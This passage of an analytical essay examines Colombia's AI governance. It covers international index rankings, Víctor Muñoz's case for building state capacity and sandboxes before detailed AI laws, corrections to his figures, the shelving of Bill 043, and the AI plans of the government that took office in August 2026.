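| Resilience | 10% | 50.28 | 10th | Argentina, 70.03 |

Colombia ranked above Uruguay, Argentina and Peru on policy capacity, which covers a government's AI vision and commitment, but below all three overall. Its third place in the region for development and diffusion is a modest result, because Latin America and the Caribbean had the lowest average of the nine regions on that pillar.

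Colombia's seventh place for public sector adoption is the result that fits least well with its claim to leadership, since its reputation rests on its work with public bodies. The ranking is not a judgment of Muñoz, who had been out of government for three years. Iida and colleagues partly inferred adoption from how well governments deliver services online, rather than counting working AI systems.

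### Why one ranking flatters Colombia and another does not

A 2025 summary of Colombia's national AI policy gives two ranks that seem to contradict each other. Colombia was 53rd of 193 countries on the Oxford Insights index, which is in the top 28%, and 48th of 62 on the Global AI Index, a ranking by the British news company Tortoise Media, which is in the bottom quarter. The Oxford figure is from the 2023 edition, so it was out of date when the summary appeared. The Tortoise figure is probably also from 2023, when that index ranked 62 countries.

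Most of the gap comes from which countries each list includes. Oxford Insights tries to include every country it can, and more than 100 of the countries it ranked below Colombia in 2023 were not among Tortoise's 62. If Oxford Insights had ranked only its own top 62, Colombia would still have been 53rd, which is worse than its position on the Global AI Index. The two groups of 62 are not identical, but the comparison shows that "top 28%" mainly reflects the number of poor and very small countries ranked below Colombia.

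The two indices also measure different things. Tortoise scores countries on investment, innovation and implementation, so its scores depend heavily on private funding, researchers and companies, all areas where Colombia is weak. In the 2023 scores published by Hankins and colleagues, Colombia ranked 31st in the world for government but 74th for its technology sector.

Even that 74th place calls for some caution. One of the countries with a higher technology score was Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people. Oxford Insights had estimated more than 40% of Nauru's data from other countries' figures.

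### The regional index and the government's own diagnosis

A comparison within the region avoids some of these problems. The *Latin American Index of Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), or ILIA, by Chile's national AI centre (CENIA) and the United Nations economic commission for the region (ECLAC), sorts 19 countries into pioneers, adopters and explorers. The pioneers in 2025 were Chile, Brazil and Uruguay, each with more than 60 points, according to ECLAC's *ILIA 2025*. Colombia was one of eight adopters, a group that also included Ecuador, Costa Rica and the Dominican Republic. It was also an adopter in 2024, behind the same three pioneers, and Muñoz cited the 2024 groups in an essay that year.

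Chile's role in producing ILIA is a reason to be careful about Chile's own position in the index, but it does not explain Colombia's. Oxford Insights, which has no such connection, also placed Brazil, Chile and Uruguay ahead of Colombia in both 2023 and 2025.

ECLAC is also more sceptical about published strategies. Its *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* reported that more countries in the region had national strategies, but without financing or ways to carry them out. The OECD and CAF had found much the same three years earlier. ECLAC also found that the region produces 6.6% of world output but received only 1.12% of world investment in AI. The region's shortage of AI talent relative to the world average had grown since 2022, according to the index.

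Colombia's own government concluded in CONPES 4144, the national AI policy approved in February 2025, that the country had a low capacity to research, develop and adopt AI and to use it ethically and sustainably. President Petro's officials had a reason to describe a large problem, because they were proposing a new programme, and little reason to flatter the Duque government's record. But their diagnosis agrees with Colombia's place in ILIA and its low technology scores from Oxford Insights.

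The diagnosis also means that Colombia's capacity was still low after it had completed nearly all of the previous policy, CONPES 3975, though five years may be too short for spending on education and research to show results.

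## Muñoz's case for building institutions before detailed AI laws

Muñoz starts from low state capacity in *Inteligencia artificial* (2024), a problem that Colombia's own government acknowledged in 2025. Fundación Carolina, a Spanish foundation for cooperation with Latin America, published the essay in November 2024. Muñoz is its only author, so it is a better guide to his views than the 2021 paper he wrote with colleagues.

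### The argument and its missing premise

Muñoz begins by defining governance as the way governments, companies and civil society together direct, manage and supervise AI. Regulation is only one of its instruments. This definition is close to the "collaborative governance" of the 2021 paper.

He then argues that Latin America differs from the OECD, UNESCO and the European Union more in its ability to apply ethical principles than in the principles themselves. The region lacks specialised supervisors, trained staff, money for rigorous assessments, and technical specifications for checking AI systems. He recommends building these before adopting complex legal frameworks in full. Meanwhile, the region should use regulatory sandboxes, which are temporary, supervised settings for testing new products, and add fuller rules in stages.

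Muñoz's conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that rules a government cannot enforce achieve little. This is plausible for duties that take expertise to check. An agency without engineers, for example, cannot judge whether a hospital's diagnostic software is accurate enough. But an ordinary court can decide whether a ministry told an applicant that it had used AI, or whether a person reviewed the decision. The argument therefore supports delaying rules that take expertise to enforce, but not simpler ones like these.

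In the body of the essay, Muñoz writes that the staged approach "podría ser" (could be) the best one, but in the conclusions he writes that the region "debe" (must) adopt it. He does not say what the stages are, and he gives no budget, timetable or test of when a country is ready for binding law. These omissions are the essay's biggest weakness, because a government that never wanted to regulate AI could cite the essay indefinitely to justify waiting.

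The premise about shared principles is only partly supported. Muñoz cites five Latin American countries that had signed up to the OECD AI Principles, and he could have added Chile and Mexico, which adhered as OECD members. But he also writes that the region's declarations are not yet fully aligned with OECD, UNESCO and EU frameworks, and that they emphasise inclusion and digital skills more than the risks of opaque systems. Governments that agree on general principles can still disagree about which risks justify a law.

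### Three regional declarations

Muñoz cites a set of declarations as evidence of a common Latin American position. The Santiago (2023) and Montevideo (2024) declarations came from summits that UNESCO and CAF organised. Twenty countries signed the Santiago declaration, according to *Sandboxes para la IA en países de América Latina y Europa* (Camacho Gutiérrez, 2025), a study for the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales. Muñoz reads both declarations as calls for countries to cooperate on AI's risks, adopt common standards of transparency, accountability and data protection, and make their rules more compatible.

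The Cartagena declaration of 2024 also dealt with compatible rules, and Muñoz credits Colombia with leading it. Gustavo Petro was president by then, so Muñoz was praising the government that had replaced his own. His praise is some evidence that Colombia's AI diplomacy survived a change of president, but it doesn't show whether the country's agencies had become more capable.

The Montevideo summit also produced a regional roadmap for 2024 and 2025, with five lines of action. Governments were to lead a working group on each, with technical and financial help from UNESCO and CAF, and review progress every six months. The topics included the protection of vulnerable groups and digital skills, the latter because the roadmap classed more than a quarter of the region's jobs as at risk from automation. The six-monthly reviews are the closest the essay comes to a staged plan, but Muñoz does not say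 what result would count as success.

His description of Latin American initiatives as mostly declarative is now out of date. El Salvador has since passed a law to promote AI, which created a national AI agency, and Peru has approved detailed regulations under its own AI law, as IT en Línea (2025) reported. El Salvador reversed the order Muñoz recommends by creating the institution through the law. But the agency's main job is to promote AI, so it is weak evidence that legislation produces good supervisors.

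### How a regulatory sandbox works

The most concrete part of Muñoz's proposal is the sandbox, which his later essay describes as companies and regulators testing a new technology together while the regulator protects consumers and collects information for better rules. He had already called the sandbox "el camino correcto" (the right path) in the title of a column for Semana on 29 September 2020.

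The column appeared two weeks after Colombia created a sandbox for financial technology through Ministerio de Hacienda's *Decreto 1234 de 2020* (2020). The process, much of which Ossa Daza, Vitorla and Montoya Jurado (2020), in *Colombia Launches Regulatory Sandbox for Fintechs*, described for investors, works roughly like this:

1. A company finds that existing rules prevent it from offering a new product, and asks the Financial Superintendence, Colombia's financial regulator, for exemptions.
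2. The regulator decides whether to admit the company and on what conditions. If it agrees, it grants a temporary licence of up to two years.
3. The company offers the product to real customers under supervision, and reports what happens.
4. When the test ends, the company moves to an ordinary licence or closes the product down. The regulator can use the results to propose a change in the rules.

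The Superintendence already had a narrower sandbox, laArenera, for products that needed a waiver only from its own rules, as Lexir's *Del sandbox, la innovación financiera y otros demonios* (2023) explains. One graduate of the early Colombian sandbox was Tyba, a service that lets people invest small sums in certain funds without visiting an office. It launched in May 2020, according to IBA's *The success of the Colombian Regulatory Sandbox*. Tyba benefits customers, but its success does not show that the sandbox led to better rules.

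Cryptocurrencies were a harder test. On 16 September 2020, according to CriptoNoticias, Muñoz announced on Twitter that the Superintendence would invite financial firms to try moving money into and out of cryptoassets, to gather evidence for a regulatory framework. Laura Clavijo later told the same site that the pilot had allowed regulators to learn how people used these assets. But Erick Rincón, president of the industry association Colombia FinTech, said in 2021 that some of the pilot's nine partnerships had not started and that results would not arrive until December 2022, when the Duque government would be out of office. Rincón called the sandbox necessary but insufficient, and wanted proper regulation after more than four years of official work on the subject.

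A financial sandbox also had an established regulator with expert staff and a body of detailed rules from which to grant exemptions, both of which an AI sandbox in Colombia would mostly lack. A country with no AI authority and no AI law has less to offer companies beyond relief from other rules, such as those on privacy or health. Sandboxes can train regulators, but the country must first create and fund a regulatory agency.

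Muñoz's former office worked with CAF on a sandbox model for AI. The Duque government credited that model in Ministerio de Comercio, Industria y Turismo's *Decreto 1732 de 2021* (2021), which extended sandboxes to other regulated industries. According to Camacho Gutiérrez, Colombia had completed the second phase of its AI sandbox by the end of 2023, while Chile, Brazil and Mexico were still consulting the public about theirs. But she found it unclear whether the AI sandboxes she studied in Latin America and Europe worked as places to learn, or to test products without legal risk.

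### Spanish-language data, small models and electricity

Muñoz is also concerned that Spanish makes up at most 1.68% of the data used to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He argues that this makes the models worse at understanding Spanish speakers' cultures and more likely to reproduce bias. Besides building institutions, he wants governments to create open collections of Spanish text that reflect the region's diversity, get developers to use them, and support models built in the region.

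Muñoz proposes small language models, which need less computing power and are easier to adapt to one task, as an answer to the shortage of infrastructure. This is sensible for a ministry that needs to sort complaints or search its own documents. The case for building large models locally is weaker. A language's small share of the training data does not show how badly a model performs in it, because models carry over much of what they learn from one language to another, and Muñoz offers no tests of their performance in Spanish.

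He asks governments to plan where data centres go, strengthen electricity grids and prioritise renewable power. His 2026 study with Balmaseda and Melguizo later supported this with estimates of what an electricity shortage would cost the region.

Several of the essay's figures need correcting or updating.

| In the essay | Correction or update |
|---|---|
| The AI market will exceed 590 "billones" of dollars by 2031, or 14% of the world economy | A Spanish "billón" is a trillion, so the sum is larger than the whole world economy. If Muñoz meant 590 billion, the share is under 1%. |
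| Data centres account for about 1% of world energy consumption | The International Energy Agency's 2025 estimate was about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, roughly doubling in volume by 2030. |
| The region has no high-performance computing cluster | The UN report he cites was about the world's top 100 clusters. Brazil has several supercomputers. |
| Developers train models on 238 documents in Spanish, against 26,910 in English | This cannot be a count of training texts, since large models learn from billions of web pages. |
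| Colombia has applied UNESCO's readiness method | UNESCO published Colombia's assessment in October 2025, eleven months after the essay. |

These mistakes make the essay a poor source for statistics, but they do not undermine the claim that the region is short of capacity, for which ILIA and Colombia's own policy documents are better evidence.

### Europe and California

The comparison with the European Union matters more to Muñoz's argument. He contrasts the binding duties and supervisors of the EU's AI Act with Latin America's softer approach. In one passage he writes that the Act prohibits high-risk systems, which is wrong and contradicts his own correct explanation earlier in the essay. The Act bans a short list of uses as unacceptable, such as certain forms of manipulation. Companies may sell high-risk systems, for example in health or education, if they assess them beforehand and continue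 to monitor them. The error makes the European model seem much harsher than it is, and so makes the case for waiting look stronger.

Muñoz also describes California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, as if it were still under consideration. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it on 29 September 2024, more than six weeks before the essay appeared. A year after the veto, California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to disclose their safety practices. SB 53 is a better example of regulating in stages.

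A government can pass a law first and phase in its duties, as the EU did. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, its bans applied from February 2025, and most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of those duties until as late as December 2027, partly because technical standards were not ready. This supports Muñoz's warning about complexity, since even the EU's much larger administration could not prepare in time. But the law had already required member states to name supervisors and set a date for them to be ready, which a general promise to build capacity does not do.

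### Three objections

Legal duties may need to come before capable agencies. Finance ministries rarely pay for inspectors when there are no rules to enforce, and an agency normally needs a law before it can demand documents or impose fines. Muñoz could reply that a law without money creates an agency only on paper, and that he opposes complex frameworks rather than all legislation. That reply is reasonable, but if a supervisor needs legal powers, building institutions first still requires at least a short law. Colombia tried voluntary guidance from 2021, and four years later UNESCO found that the country still had no public authority for AI.

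People may also be harmed while the state prepares. Data protection, consumer law and the right to due process cover part of the gap, and Camacho Gutiérrez points out that a country without an AI law is not a legal vacuum. These protections help less when people do not know that software was involved in a decision. Muñoz takes some of the risks seriously, and told Semana in October 2026 that AI can be a useful source of emotional support but that people should be very careful about using it as a psychologist. A guide for public bodies does not cover that use, which takes place between private companies and their customers.

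Finally, sandboxes can favour the companies inside them. Camacho Gutiérrez, drawing on European legal research, warns that participants may face easier conditions than competitors who launch the same product outside the sandbox. Customers may not have given informed consent to the experiment, and it may be unclear who compensates them if it goes wrong. Regulators can reduce these problems with open applications, published conditions and results, and full liability for harm to customers. Muñoz does not discuss such safeguards in the essay, although he invests in technology start-ups, the kind of company sandboxes are meant to attract.

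### What happened to Bill 043

The Petro government tried to regulate AI with Bill 043 of 2025, which its science and information technology ministries presented as an adaptive law that would encourage innovation. The science ministry's guide, *ABC del Proyecto de Ley* (Minciencias, 2025), lists managing risks, protecting rights and strengthening scientific capacity among the bill's aims. The bill would have created a national AI authority, sorted systems by risk and required impact assessments for high-risk ones. It also had chapters on research, training and jobs. The bill therefore combined the institutions Muñoz wants with the detailed rules he would postpone. Experts warned that it would work only if the state had the capacity to carry it out, according to El Cronista's *Cambian las escuelas*.

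The most detailed critique is *Intervención ciudadana colectiva* (2026) by the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor, a forum that two Colombian universities run for officials, companies, civil society and academics. Individual contributors complained that the bill concentrated supervision in the science ministry, that its maximum fine of 3,000 monthly minimum wages might not deter large companies, and that it required no public register of high-risk systems. One objected that the bill defined a sandbox by "regulatory exemptions" without specifying their scope, and preferred the EU's definition, which requires a plan, a time limit and supervision.

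The forum's group on risk agreed on a closed list of prohibited practices, with technical standards that officials could update without a new law. It was divided over whether to make risk management compulsory from the start. Some members wanted to phase it in, having learned from Colombia's controls on money laundering that an effective system can still be too complex and burdensome. The group's approach improves on Muñoz's proposal because the group specified which rules should not wait. However, only 35 of the 135 people who joined the online session were still there at the end, so the results don't measure public opinion.

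The bill received urgent status and permission for a joint committee session, according to Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletin Informativo LexTIC No.10* (2026). In Congreso de Colombia's *Informe de Ponencia Positiva para primer debate* (2025), its sponsors recommended it for a first debate. Yet Congress shelved the combined text of more than 13 AI initiatives on 19 June 2026 without a vote. A month later, at least three new general bills were in progress, according to Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular* (2026).

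Lozano (2026) complained in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley* that there was no debate, so the bill's failure was not a judgment on its contents. It does show a practical risk of putting everything into one law, because the national authority, which might have attracted wider support by itself, failed along with the more contentious parts.

### The government that took office in August 2026

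The question was still open when President Abelardo de la Espriella took office. Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) reported that AI regulation was on the new government's agenda, but that Congress was handling the discussion. In *Regulación inteligente*, a column published that month, Viloria Núñez (2026) argued that Colombia also needed capable institutions, with technical leadership, coordination and sector regulators that kept their existing powers. Viloria Núñez argued that this would be cheaper than a large new agency and would use the financial regulator's experience with sandboxes.

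The president has been more specific about using AI than about supervising it. According to Radio Santa Fe's *De La Espriella proyecta convertir a Colombia en el primer país* (2026), he promised in September to make Colombia the first "AI-native" country in Latin America and to turn AI into state policy, with David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nu, as his main unpaid adviser. Vélez knows how to build a technology company, but his bank operates in Colombia under the kind of regulation the government may want to change. In November the state purchasing agency published a draft guide to using AI in public contracting, according to El Espectador's *Gobierno busca integrar la IA a la contratación estatal* (2026).

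Relying on guides and private expertise is close to what Muñoz did in government. But the president also wants a "smaller, more efficient and modern" state, as quoted by Murcia (2026) in *David Vélez será asesor ad honorem del Gobierno para impulsar la IA*, while Muñoz's plan depends on hiring people who can test AI systems and question the companies that sell them. A smaller state can still hire them if it moves money from routine paperwork to technical staff. If the government cuts jobs and automates contracting before it has those people, it will reverse the order Muñoz proposes.
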